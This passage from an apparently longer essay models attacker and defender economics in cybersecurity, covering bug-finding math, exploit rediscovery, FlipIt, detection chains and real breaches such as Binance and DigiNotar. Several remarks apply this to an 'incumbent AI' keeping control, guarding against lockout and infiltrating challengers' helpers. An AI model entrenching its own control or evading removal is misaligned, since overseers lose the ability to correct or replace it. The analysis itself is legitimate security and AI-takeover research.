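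### Paddy and Brian

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, gave the best-known form of the argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined that Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. Brian's job is to stop him by finding the flaws in the computer's software first.

Anderson supposed that the software was about the size of Windows 2000 and had a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs, help from allied governments and 10 million hours of testing a year.

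If a system has a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, a tester finds a bug about every 1,000 hours. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds one. Anderson wrote that Brian, the defender, finds 100,000 in a year and has a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's. But by Anderson's own inputs, Brian's ten million hours of testing would find 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance is 1 percent.

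The slip makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is. He wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian would have only about a 10 percent chance of having found the first bug by then, despite doing 10,000 times as much work as Paddy. Anderson concluded that "even a very moderately resourced attacker" can break anything large and complex.

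### The general case

Suppose there are N flaws, and finding any given one takes M hours of searching on average. The defender searches for H hours and fixes every flaw it finds, and then the attacker searches for h hours.

In each hour, a searcher has one chance in M of hitting a given flaw. The chance that the flaw escapes H hours of searching is (1 − 1/M)^H, which is practically the same as exp(−H/M) when M is large. So the defender leaves about N × exp(−H/M) flaws open. If h is far smaller than M, the attacker has a chance of about h/M of finding each of them. The attacker's expected number of finds is therefore:

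N × (h/M) × exp(−H/M)

With Anderson's numbers and no defender, Paddy would find one hole on average in his 1,000 hours, and has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. Brian's 10 million hours of searching lower that average from 1 to 0.99. Ten billion hours would lower it to about 0.00005.

Brian has to search for about 693 million hours to halve the number of flaws Paddy can expect to find. Paddy can cancel that by working 2,000 hours instead of 1,000. In this sense, one hole outweighs a large budget. But each further halving takes Brian the same 693 million hours, while Paddy has to double his hours every time. After ten halvings, Paddy would need about a million hours to expect as many finds as he did at the start. After 13.8 billion hours, Brian expects to have left fewer than one flaw open, so Paddy can't expect to find even one, however long he looks. At Brian's original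 pace, that much searching would take almost 1,400 years.

It would be far cheaper for Brian to reduce N, the number of flaws. Anderson considered three ways to do this:

- **Counting only the dangerous bugs.** Perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs the hours of about 100 people, or a grey market in which people trade what they find. Brian's chance of finding any particular flaw stays at 1 percent.
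- **Fixing a whole class at once.** If half of the dangerous bugs are of one type, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into working software) might remove them all. That would halve Paddy's finds in one step and save Brian those 693 million hours.
- **Shrinking the critical part.** If the code that security depends on were small enough to have only 100 flaws, each as hard to find as before, Paddy would expect one find in 10,000 years.

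Anderson doubted that software makers would take the third route, because a small, strict core makes work harder for the developers they want to attract. Software mathematically proven correct would take the same idea further.

### Does old code get safer?

The formula assumes that no new flaws appear, that all flaws are equally hard to find, and that the defender fixes each one as soon as it is found.

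If searching for flaws in a program depletes them, people should find fewer as the program ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not show such a decline. His data did not rule out that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate for a long time.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found a more encouraging answer in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. The study traced each flaw back to the version that introduced it, which Rescorla's database did not do reliably. People reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years, and 87 of them had been there since the first version in the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found about two-thirds of them by the end, which would leave about 42. Shi, Zou and colleagues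 later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, and found that both became more secure with age.

The improvement was slow, though. People took more than two and a half years to report the first half of the 87 old flaws, and at the end of the study the model still predicted that another would be reported about every six weeks. Ozment and Schechter warned that the number of reports depends on how many people are looking and how skilled they are, which nobody had recorded. Reports could fall because bug hunters had moved on to other software.

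### Easy flaws and hard ones

Ozment and Schechter tried seven models on the flaws found in OpenBSD, and only a logarithmic one fit the data. In that model, the rate of discovery keeps falling, but ever more slowly. Exponential models did not fit, so the flaws did not run out as the formula predicts. We would expect this if some flaws are much harder to find than others, because testers find the easy ones first.

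Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that when some flaws are harder to find than others, the chance of hitting one after t hours of testing falls roughly as K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the software about ten times as reliable.

The table compares the two versions for an attacker with 1,000 hours. K is set so that they agree when the defender has searched for 10 million hours.

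| Defender's search | Attacker's expected finds if all flaws are equally hard | Attacker's expected finds if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 million hours | 0.90 | 0.099 |
| 1 billion hours | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
| 10 billion hours | 0.00005 | 0.00099 |
| 20 billion hours | 0.000000002 | 0.0005 |

When some flaws are harder to find than others, every increase in the defender's hours reduces what the attacker finds. Going from 10 million to a billion hours cuts the attacker's finds by 99 percent, compared with less than two-thirds when all flaws are equally hard. But the flaws never suddenly run out, as they do when all are equally hard. Past about 6.5 billion hours, the attacker does better when difficulty varies, because a few very hard flaws remain.

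How hard a bug is to find also depends on who is looking. Anderson noted that after one person has tested software until it seems very reliable, a second tester will quickly find several new bugs. If Paddy thinks differently from Brian's staff, many of their 10 million hours of testing don't reduce his chance of finding a bug they missed.

### New flaws and slow patches

Developers also add new flaws as they work. Of the 140 OpenBSD flaws, 53 came from code that developers added or changed during the study, and Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

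Suppose programmers add 10,000 new bugs a year to Anderson's million. Brian, working at full capacity, fixes 10,000 a year, so the total stays at a million. A defender who searched for 10 billion hours every year would keep the total at around 1,000. Paddy would then expect to find 0.001 bugs a year, about 20 times as many as the formula gives after 10 billion hours of searching if no new bugs were added.

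But changes to the code also remove flaws. Researchers who find and sell flaws told RAND that most of theirs become unusable because somebody rewrites the code, often without knowing about the flaw.

The assumption of instant patching is the least realistic. ShinyHunters' victims in September 2026 had gone more than three months without installing Oracle's patch, and software makers can be slow too. Anderson cites a 1980s study that found IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time somebody reported them. If Brian finds 10,000 bugs a year and users take 90 days on average to install each fix, about 2,500 bugs are known and still open at any moment. If Paddy can look up one of those, he doesn't need 1,000 hours of testing.

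Some of the best searchers also never report what they find. In his 2001 paper, Anderson gave the example of a US intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. So H should include only the hours of people who report what they find.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

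Anderson had to guess how likely Brian was to find Paddy's bug. Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured something close to that likelihood in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. RAND got access to records of just over 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, built between 2002 and 2016 by a private research group that RAND code-named BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public.

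The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after BUSBY found it. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8 percent of the flaws in BUSBY's collection.

These two results don't quite agree. Ablon and Bogart found that a constant risk of discovery fitted their data well, and an average life of 6.9 years then implies a risk of about 13 percent a year. The lifetime comes from a smaller set of 127 exploits, which leaves out those that code changes had broken, and the 5.8 percent is the median of yearly rates that varied a lot. The true figure is therefore probably between 6 and 13 percent. Anderson's mistaken 10 percent is in that range, and the correct answer to his calculation, 1 percent, is well below it. However, RAND was measuring discovery by everyone in the world who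 looked for flaws and published them, a much larger group than one army's testers.

Others have disputed the RAND figures. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the dataset is small and may be unusual, and that it measures how often flaws become public, not how often rival spies secretly find the same ones. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted Brown, of the security company Exodus, who put the average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. RAND's own data partly supports him, because the flaws that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only about 1.4 years. Even one year is long compared with the time an attacker needs, since BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

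A low rate of rediscovery doesn't show a defender how much fixing one flaw will hinder an attacker. In the formula, the chance that two searchers find the same flaw depends on M, how hard each flaw is to find, and on the hours they spend, but not on N. Ablon and Bogart similarly said that overlap could be low because flaws are plentiful or because they are very hard to find. If they are plentiful, fixing one leaves an attacker with many others, but if they are scarce and hard to find, each fix could set the attacker back by months.

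The formula also treats an hour of Paddy's work as equal to an hour of anyone else's. Experts told Ablon and Bogart that between 300 and 3,000 people have the top level of skill at finding flaws and exploiting them reliably. An attacker without such skill has to pay for it. The FBI reportedly spent about $1 million on a technique for unlocking one iPhone. Tools also cost money to maintain. In a separate report, RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for a military programme would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year.

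So Anderson's "moderately resourced" attacker needs either rare skill or a fair amount of money, at least when the target keeps its software up to date. That may be why researchers saw no zero-days in the Lapsus$ intrusions. The group found it much cheaper to look for other holes, such as a support worker who would reset a password.

### When both sides spend more

Anderson compared the state of computer security in 2001 to air warfare in the 1920s and 1930s, when attack was easier than defence. He also noted that the advantage had shifted before, to defenders with the machine gun in the First World War and back to attackers with the tank in the Second.

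In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws to study what happens when both sides increase their investment together. In both models, growth in investment favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

The bug-hunting formula shows how this can happen. Suppose Paddy always has one hour for every 10,000 of Brian's:

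| Brian's hours | Paddy's hours | Paddy's expected finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 9 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 37 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 0.05 |

At first, neither side has searched more than a small part of the software, so Brian rarely finds a flaw before Paddy does, and Paddy finds more flaws as his hours increase. The turning point is when Brian's hours equal M, which is a billion here. Beyond that, Brian has already found most of the flaws Paddy could find, and increasing both budgets makes Paddy worse off.

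RAND's data gives a rough idea of how far away that point is. If the risk of discovery is constant, a flaw's average life is the time outsiders take to search for M hours. For the software BUSBY studied, that was about seven years. Code that stays the same for that long, while outsiders search it that heavily, would reach the turning point. OpenBSD might, since 61 percent of its code had not changed after seven and a half years, but software that its makers rewrite every few years would not.

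The result also depends on the flaws eventually running out. If difficulty varies and the attacker's finds fall as K/t, doubling both budgets does not change the expected number of finds. The same is true if programmers keep adding new flaws at a steady rate. So more spending on both sides should help defenders most where the software is small and changes slowly. AI tools that find flaws would act like extra hours for whoever has them, so their effect depends partly on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

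Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the balance varies across cyberspace, depending on the skills and technology of the organizations involved and on what each side wants to achieve. In her view, attackers have done well mainly because defenders manage their systems poorly and because attackers usually have simpler goals.

Slayton's main example was Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged equipment at Iran's nuclear facilities. According to Ablon and Bogart, it relied on four zero-days. Slayton estimated that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than defense cost Iran. Causing a precise physical effect is expensive, even for an attacker who can get in.

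Her argument shows a gap in the bug-hunting formula, which treats finding a bug as winning. That is reasonable for Paddy, who only wants to copy a list, but much less reasonable for a challenger, because taking lasting control away from an incumbent AI would be a more demanding goal than Stuxnet's.

### Weakest links

So far we have assumed that the defender's hours are spread evenly over the whole system. In practice, some parts get a lot of attention and others get almost none, which is probably the most common reason a single hole defeats a large budget.

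Suppose Brian spends 10 billion hours on 99 percent of the code but nobody checks one old device driver, which contains 1 percent of the flaws. If Paddy searches only the driver, he has 100 times fewer flaws to find but finds each one 100 times faster. He can expect to find one flaw in 1,000 hours, the same as if Brian had done nothing. Anderson made the same point about smartcard drivers in Linux. Volunteers find them boring to test, but an enemy government might not. He noted, however, that focusing helps only if attackers are better than defenders at choosing where to look. If Paddy picks a part of the code at random, he will usually pick one that Brian has already searched.

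Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Anderson summarizes a model by the economist Hal Varian in which security may depend on the defenders' total effort, the effort of the best defender, or the effort of the worst. Finding bugs in widely used software is close to the total-effort case. Each participant does less than is ideal for the group, but the software gets more reliable as more people join.

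A company's suppliers are closer to the third. If Tarn Freight's help-desk contractor still uses codes sent by text, extra spending at the other suppliers doesn't protect Tarn from an intruder who comes in through the help desk. Adding another supplier can't make Tarn safer, and it makes Tarn less safe if the new supplier is weaker than all the others.

So the size of a budget may matter less than who has a reason to spend it well. Anderson compared banks in the US with banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the US and on the customer in the other countries. US banks spent less on security, but they spent their money more effectively and suffered much less fraud.

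A defender can also put one barrier behind all its weak points. Suppose Tarn has 100 suppliers with access to its systems, and each has a 1 percent chance of letting an intruder in during a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. If every supplier halves its risk, the chance falls only to 39 percent. Suppose Tarn instead requires one of its employees to approve any supplier account's access to the customer database. If that stops nine intruders in ten, the chance that one reaches the database falls to about 10 percent.

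The barrier does better because it adds an obstacle to every route, while an attacker needs only one of the suppliers to fail. The barrier only works if it doesn't share a weakness with the routes it blocks. At Bybit, three approvers shared a weakness because they all relied on the same web page.

### Ten chances to be caught

Defenders have their own slogan, that an intruder has to avoid every alarm because the defender needs only one to go off. Getting in is usually only the first step, and the intruders at Tarn needed several more to reach the database.

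If an intrusion takes ten steps and each has a 30 percent chance of alerting the defender, the chance that nobody notices is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Paddy had a 63 percent chance of finding a flaw in his first year, but his chance of finding one and then getting through ten such steps unnoticed is less than 2 percent, even though Brian has hardly reduced the number of flaws.

This calculation is as sensitive to its assumptions as Anderson's. If each step has only a 10 percent chance of raising an alarm, about 35 percent of intrusions go unnoticed. The number of steps matters too. At 30 percent per step, an intruder who needs only three steps has a 34 percent chance of going unnoticed. Single sign-on can save an intruder several steps, as the University of Pennsylvania hacker claimed. Separating systems from each other adds steps.

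The alarms also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Suppose half of all companies have good monitoring, with a 60 percent chance of noticing each step, and the other half have alarms that nobody reads. The average chance of detection is still 30 percent per step. But because the companies with good monitoring catch nearly every intruder and the others catch none, half of all intrusions go unnoticed, instead of the 3 percent expected with independent alarms.

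In CISA's red team test, the organization responded to three of the 13 deliberately noisy actions, or 23 percent. If those responses were typical and independent, an intruder would have about a 7 percent chance of getting through ten steps unnoticed. Yet the team had earlier gone unnoticed for months, which suggests that the alarms shared a common fault, although the team was probably more careful then.

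An alarm only helps if somebody acts on it before the intruder finishes. Most of the money left Binance within about 20 minutes, so an alert that took an hour to reach the right person would have come too late to save it. The response also has to remove the intruder permanently, which Binance's response in June failed to do. An attacker who can start again after each detection, with a 3 percent chance of success each time, needs about 25 attempts for a better than even chance of getting through at least once, but a challenger to an incumbent AI may get only one attempt.

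## What do the intruders win, and how long do they keep it?

Intruders can copy data, steal money, halt the victim's operations, destroy the organization, or take lasting control of it. These outcomes are listed from least to most serious, judged by how much of its ability to run itself the victim loses. That doesn't always match the financial loss. Binance lost about sixty times as much money as MGM Resorts, but MGM lost more of its ability to operate, and some of its guests' room keys stopped working.

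| Victim | What the intruders did | Cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022 | Copied source code | None published | Never stopped operating |
| Bybit, 2025 | Stole money | About $1.5 billion | Replaced customers' ether in about three days |
| Binance, 2026 | Stole money | About $6.3 billion | First withdrawals after two days, nearly all after four weeks |
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | Halted operations | About $100 million | About ten days |
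| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | Halted operations | About £300 million in expected profit, before insurance | Online clothing orders began again after 46 days |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Halted operations | An estimated £1.9 billion across the British economy | Factories began to restart after more than five weeks |
| Hacking Team, 2015 | Nearly destroyed the company | Customers and an export licence | New owners bought it in 2019 |
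| DigiNotar, 2011 | Destroyed the company | The whole business | None |
| Code Spaces, 2014 | Destroyed the company | The whole business | None |
| KNP Logistics, 2023 | Destroyed the company | The business and about 700 jobs | None |

The cost figures cover different things. MGM reported its own lost earnings to US regulators, while Marks & Spencer forecast its lost profit before its insurers paid out about £100 million. The Jaguar Land Rover estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, and includes losses at thousands of suppliers and dealers. A claim of responsibility for that attack appeared on the Telegram channel Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, but this is weak evidence of who did it.

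Some of these three companies' losses came from removing the intruders. All three switched off some of their own systems to contain them, then brought the systems back gradually, when they chose to. They could also afford the wait. The £300 million cost to Marks & Spencer was about a third of its profit the year before, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan so that Jaguar Land Rover could pay its suppliers.

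### Stolen billions, partly frozen

A theft can destroy a financial firm if its customers all try to leave at once. Binance stopped withdrawals for two days and used that time to replace about 95 percent of the stolen tokens from its own treasury and emergency funds. When withdrawals resumed on 1 November, customers withdrew a net $3.64 billion in the first nine and a half hours, according to Financial Express' *What happened after Binance resumed withdrawals post $6.3 billion hack* (2026). That was 2.1 percent of the assets Binance held. The next day Binance put the net outflow at $4.7 billion, which it could still survive.

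Bybit kept withdrawals open, and it borrowed and bought enough ether to cover what its customers had lost. In both cases the exchange took the loss and its customers were paid in full or nearly so.

Companies that issue some of the stolen tokens froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent, of the Binance money, according to The Express Tribune's *Binance says 'withdrawal recovery work' complete after $6.3 billion crypto heist* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) counts more than $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned, and quotes a Secret Service official saying that investigators began freezing funds within minutes. On 23 November the department asked a court to let it take more than $1.1 billion of this, all of it in USDC, a token tied to the dollar. El Cronista's *US authorities target $1.1 billion in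 cryptocurrency linked to North Korean hackers* (2026) points out that the filing is only a step towards recovering the money.

Bybit did much worse, with less than 4 percent of the money frozen two months after the theft, according to its chief executive. Most of it had been ether, which has no issuer who can freeze it. The Binance thieves knew this too. iProUP (2026) reports that the FBI said they were converting the stolen money mainly into ether.

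That leaves roughly $3.4 billion before the launderers take their share, or about 12 percent of North Korea's yearly GDP. It is a very large sum for a small unit to steal. The Korea Times compares it with an estimated $22 billion that the country has earned since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, and quotes an analyst who thinks the combined income gives Kim Jong-un less reason to bargain over nuclear weapons. So the hackers have probably strengthened their country's position somewhat, but their victim is still the world's largest exchange.

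### Companies that did not survive

Well-documented cases of companies closing after a cyberattack are rare, and each had a particular cause. People often claim that 60 percent of small companies close within six months of an attack, but the National Cyber Security Alliance, the American non-profit usually credited with the figure, has disowned it.

**DigiNotar** was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July, cancelled the false certificates it could find, and kept quiet. When the Google certificate came to light at the end of August, browser makers stopped accepting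 anything DigiNotar had issued, and the company was bankrupt about three weeks later.

Investigators found that one administrator's login opened all the servers that issued certificates, so the organization was not well defended. The attacker's resources are less clear. A person claiming to be a 21-year-old Iranian took credit and said he had worked alone. But using a false certificate on that many people normally requires control over part of the network they use, which suggests that a state helped.

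**Code Spaces** stored other companies' source code on Amazon's cloud. In June 2014 an intruder got into the control panel for its Amazon account and demanded money. Staff changed passwords to lock the intruder out, but the intruder had already created spare logins and began deleting data. Within 12 hours the intruder had deleted most of the company's data, along with its backups, which were accessible from the same control panel. The company announced that it could not continue.

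**KNP Logistics** was a 158-year-old British haulage group with about 500 lorries. In June 2023 criminals using the Akira ransomware got in, reportedly by guessing an employee's password, and encrypted its records and destroyed its backups. KNP had cyber insurance, and its lorries were still running. But the haulage market was already difficult, and without its financial records KNP could not satisfy the lenders it needed. It went into administration that September.

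**Hacking Team**, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, came close. In July 2015 a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files, including its source code and customer list. The company had to ask its customers to stop using the product, and Italy withdrew its general export licence the next year. New owners bought what was left in 2019, and the company still sells spyware under the name Memento Labs.

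Phineas Fisher later wrote that the hack took one person about 100 hours, including two weeks spent finding a zero-day in a network device. If that is true, the Hacking Team breach is among the best evidence that an attacker with little money and few people can do severe damage to a technically expert victim, though this attacker was clearly skilled. The leaked files also showed that some of the company's experts used weak passwords.

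DigiNotar sold trust and Hacking Team sold secrecy, and a single exposure could ruin either. Code Spaces and KNP lost their working records and backups at the same time. MGM and Jaguar Land Rover still had casinos and factories, which no intruder could delete, and lenders who expected them to recover. None of the four ruined companies was large, and none of their attackers ended up running the business. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, but its intruder didn't gain that trust.

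### Has anyone kept control?

No small group is publicly known to have hacked its way into lasting control of a large organization. Spies have kept access for a long time, though. Intruders reportedly read internal documents at Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecoms equipment, for almost a decade. They could stay that long because they didn't interfere with how Nortel was run.

Lapsus$ came closer to control when it removed every other administrator from a company's cloud account. But the company still had its staff, bank accounts and contract with the cloud provider, and it could ask the provider to restore its access. To keep the account, the hackers would have had to stop the provider, the police and the courts from siding with the company.

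In 2008 an insider, San Francisco city network engineer Terry Childs, also kept everyone else from managing the city's main computer network for 12 days by refusing to share the passwords. The network kept running. Police arrested him, and he eventually gave the passwords to the mayor, who visited him in jail.

A takeover did last at Build Finance, a cryptocurrency project whose members made decisions by voting with tokens. In February 2022 somebody gathered enough votes to pass a proposal that gave them control of the project's software, including the power to create new tokens, and then drained about $470,000. The vote followed the project's own rules, and no court or provider could reverse it. But the project was tiny and consisted mostly of the software that the attacker now controlled.

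Small groups have also seized entire countries, but the leaders of a coup are usually officers who already command soldiers.

So far, intruders have lost control because the owner could appeal to somebody the intruders did not control. It isn't obvious whom an incumbent AI could appeal to. If there is no higher provider or court, nobody could return a system that a challenger had taken from it. But an AI that knew this would have a strong reason to make sure that no single account could lock it out.

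### Eviction as a game without an end

In a post on Lawfare, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls the steps for neutralizing a discovered cyber operation relatively straightforward. The victim cancels the stolen credentials, patches the flaws and removes the malicious software. The hard part is doing this everywhere at once. If the defenders close one route and miss another, they alert the intruder without locking them out. Binance's hackers returned three months after they were evicted in June. When Code Spaces tried to evict its intruder, the intruder began deleting the company's data.

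The defenders may also be unable to tell whether they have succeeded, because a network with no intruder looks the same as one with a quiet intruder. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game. Three of the four researchers worked for the security company RSA, which had suffered a serious intrusion in 2011, and the fourth was the cryptographer Ronald Rivest.

Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a whole network. Each has a button that always gives them control when pressed, but pressing it takes effort. Neither can see the other press, and a player learns who had control only by pressing. The attacker's press might be a full campaign to break in, and the defender's might be patching every machine, changing every password and reinstalling the important servers. Each player wants control for as much of the time as possible with as few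 presses as possible.

In the simplest version, each player presses at regular intervals and neither knows the other's timing. The defender presses every D days and the attacker every A days, where A is longer than D. The chance that the attacker presses during a given defender interval is D/A. When that happens, the attacker holds the resource for half the interval on average, because the press is equally likely to come at any point in it. The attacker therefore holds the resource for a fraction D/(2A) of the time.

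Now suppose a press costs the defender as much as one day of control is worth, and the attacker ten times as much.

1. Each press gives the attacker D/2 days of control on average and costs ten. If D is more than 20, pressing is profitable and the attacker should do it more often. If D is less than 20, the attacker should give up. Play is stable only when D is exactly 20.
2. Each day, the defender loses D/(2A) of a day to the attacker and spends 1/D on presses. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when D² = 2A. With D at 20, A is 200.
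3. The attacker's share is then 20/400, or 5 percent.

So the attacker presses a tenth as often as the defender and holds the resource for ten days out of every 200. Those ten days are worth exactly what the press cost, and the attacker's net gain is zero. If the attacker's presses cost c times as much as the defender's, the attacker holds the resource for 1/(2c) of the time. At equal costs, each side holds it half the time. If the attacker's presses cost a tenth as much as the defender's, the defender holds it only 5 percent of the time.

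The result depends on the attacker not knowing the defender's schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues found that an attacker who learns when the defender last moved can strike straight afterwards and hold the resource most of the time. An attacker can often tell that a password has changed by trying to log in. The defender can respond by moving at random intervals, since a fixed schedule, such as changing all passwords on the first of every month, makes the attacker's planning easy.

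Their main advice was to make the defender's moves quick and easy, for instance by running servers as virtual machines that staff can replace with clean copies in minutes. If the defender cleans up often enough, the attacker has no reason to play. With the numbers above, that means more often than every 20 days.

FlipIt also rules out a permanent victory, because the game never ends, every press works, and neither player can break the other's button. A player whose moves take far less effort "can effectively control the resource at all times", but only while pressing is not worth it for the other side. This fits a bank facing criminals who can always come back. It doesn't fit Code Spaces, where the defender was gone after 12 hours, or cases that end in arrests. A challenger and an incumbent would each want to end the game by taking away the other's ability to press, and FlipIt can't be used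 to predict which is more likely to succeed.

Holding several systems at once is harder than holding one. *FlipThem* extends the game to multiple resources. If an attacker controls each of three systems 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the attacker controls at least one of them about 14 percent of the time but all three only about one day in 8,000. Tarn Freight's thieves needed one database, but someone who wanted to run the company would need to control most of its systems at once and keep control of them.

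### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), gives a different reason why intruders rarely win anything lasting. In his account, hacking resembles the work of undercover agents, because both depend on secretly using the victim's own systems against it. If the victim finds out too early, the operation usually fails. Staying hidden therefore limits three things an attacker wants:

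- **Speed** is the time from starting an operation to having an effect. Learning how an unfamiliar system works takes months.
- **Intensity** covers how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Reaching more systems gives more people the chance to notice.
- **Control** is command over the target and over what happens to it. An attacker who has studied only part of a system can't be sure how the rest will react.

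Improving an attack's speed, precision or severity tends to worsen the other two. An attacker who hurries makes mistakes and gets caught, and causing a precise and severe effect requires working very slowly. Stuxnet took about five years to develop, and people discovered it because it spread far beyond its target.

Maschmeyer tested the argument on Russian operations against Ukraine, where Russia had skilled hackers, spies inside Ukrainian institutions and years to practise. Hackers spent about three months preparing to disrupt the 2014 presidential election, and Ukraine undid the damage within 20 hours. They prepared for 19 months to cut off electricity in 2015, and the power was back within six hours. They took 31 months to prepare a second attack on the grid, and its effects lasted 75 minutes. He rated the strategic value of all three as negligible.

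NotPetya, malware that spread through Ukraine in 2017, took about six months to prepare and permanently destroyed data on a huge scale. But the hackers could not confine it to Ukraine, and it did enormous damage to companies elsewhere, including some in Russia.

Five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and they aimed to weaken a state, which is harder than robbing a company. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, objected on Lawfare that Maschmeyer's verdict of limited usefulness ignored several key factors (Healey, 2022). In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that cyber operations can be useful in many settings, but held that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

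By Maschmeyer's definition the Binance theft was slow, because the hackers spent months preparing it, so it is not a counterexample even though the theft itself was quick, enormous and precise. The hackers also needed secrecy only until the money moved, since throwing them out of Binance's computers afterwards would not have reduced the loss. But an intruder who wants to keep controlling the victim has to survive discovery, when the methods that got them in stop working.

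The later article *A new and better quiet option* (Maschmeyer, 2023) separates the goals of subversion into manipulating an opponent, eroding its strength and overthrowing it. It concludes that cyber operations can achieve only erosion, except in rare cases where the hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. This casts doubt on the premise that a break-in would be enough to dislodge an incumbent AI. However, the conclusion is based on human hackers attacking states that can fall back on paper records, manual switches and soldiers.

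### What happened to the attackers

Many of the teenagers were caught. Police arrested the best-known members of Lapsus$ within months of their largest thefts. Noah Urban, a member of Scattered Spider from Florida, was 20 when a US judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in August 2025 and ordered him to pay $13 million to his victims.

ShinyHunters' attacks overlapped with arrests of its suspected members. Dutch police detained a suspect on 15 September 2026. According to KrebsOnSecurity, he had left prison in December 2025 after a conviction for earlier data thefts and was working for a security company. A week after his arrest, the group announced that it had breached the FBI's jobs site. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Arrests Another ShinyHunters Suspect Reportedly Involved in Its Jobs Portal Hack* (2026), police in Jordan detained a second suspect on 29 September, and the FBI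 announced a third arrest, in Pennsylvania, on 9 October. *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Jordanian suspect is 17 and said to be cooperating, and that the third is a 54-year-old Canadian who has written a book on negotiating with extortionists. None of the three had been convicted over these attacks when those reports appeared.

The name apparently stayed in use after the arrests, since the group's leak site was back by late November. A loose network of thousands of people can lose three members and carry on. The outlook for any one member is much worse, because a career that brings in a few million dollars may end in ten years of prison.

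Others earned very little. TeamPCP collected a large number of stolen credentials by planting malicious code in software that other companies install. KrebsOnSecurity, retelling a *Wired* story, reports that Mandiant had infiltrated the group. A Mandiant researcher passed the stolen credentials to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which cancelled them before the hackers could make much use of them. TeamPCP had partnered with ShinyHunters to sell the credentials, and the two groups blamed each other when the credentials stopped working. Australian police arrested two alleged TeamPCP leaders in August 2026. One leader claimed in an interview that the group had made only $20,000.

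Infiltrating the attackers was a cheap and effective defence. The hackers got into a great many systems but kept almost nothing, because somebody they trusted was working for their victims. Groups that recruit strangers online are especially easy to infiltrate. A challenger that needed many human helpers would face the same danger from an incumbent AI that could read their messages or pose as one of them.

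North Korea's hackers don't recruit strangers for their core work, and they are safe from arrest at home. The US charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 over the Bangladesh Bank theft and other attacks, and charged two more in 2021. As far as is publicly known, none has appeared in an American court. US officials say some of these hackers have worked from China and Russia, which are also unlikely to hand them over.

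Investigators can't reach the people responsible, so they go after the money. The Express Tribune reports that the part of the Binance haul that hasn't been frozen is moving through little-known cryptocurrency services, and that researchers expect the laundering to take months or years. Until they finish, the launderers have to avoid any token that its issuer can freeze.

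## Does AI help small attackers more than large defenders?

A small group of hackers is limited by how much work its members can do. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, and North Korea's hackers spent at least four months preparing to rob a single exchange. If AI can do most of that work for a few hundred dollars, a small group loses one of its main disadvantages. But defenders can use the same AI, and large companies often get the newest models before criminals do.

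### One criminal and 17 victims

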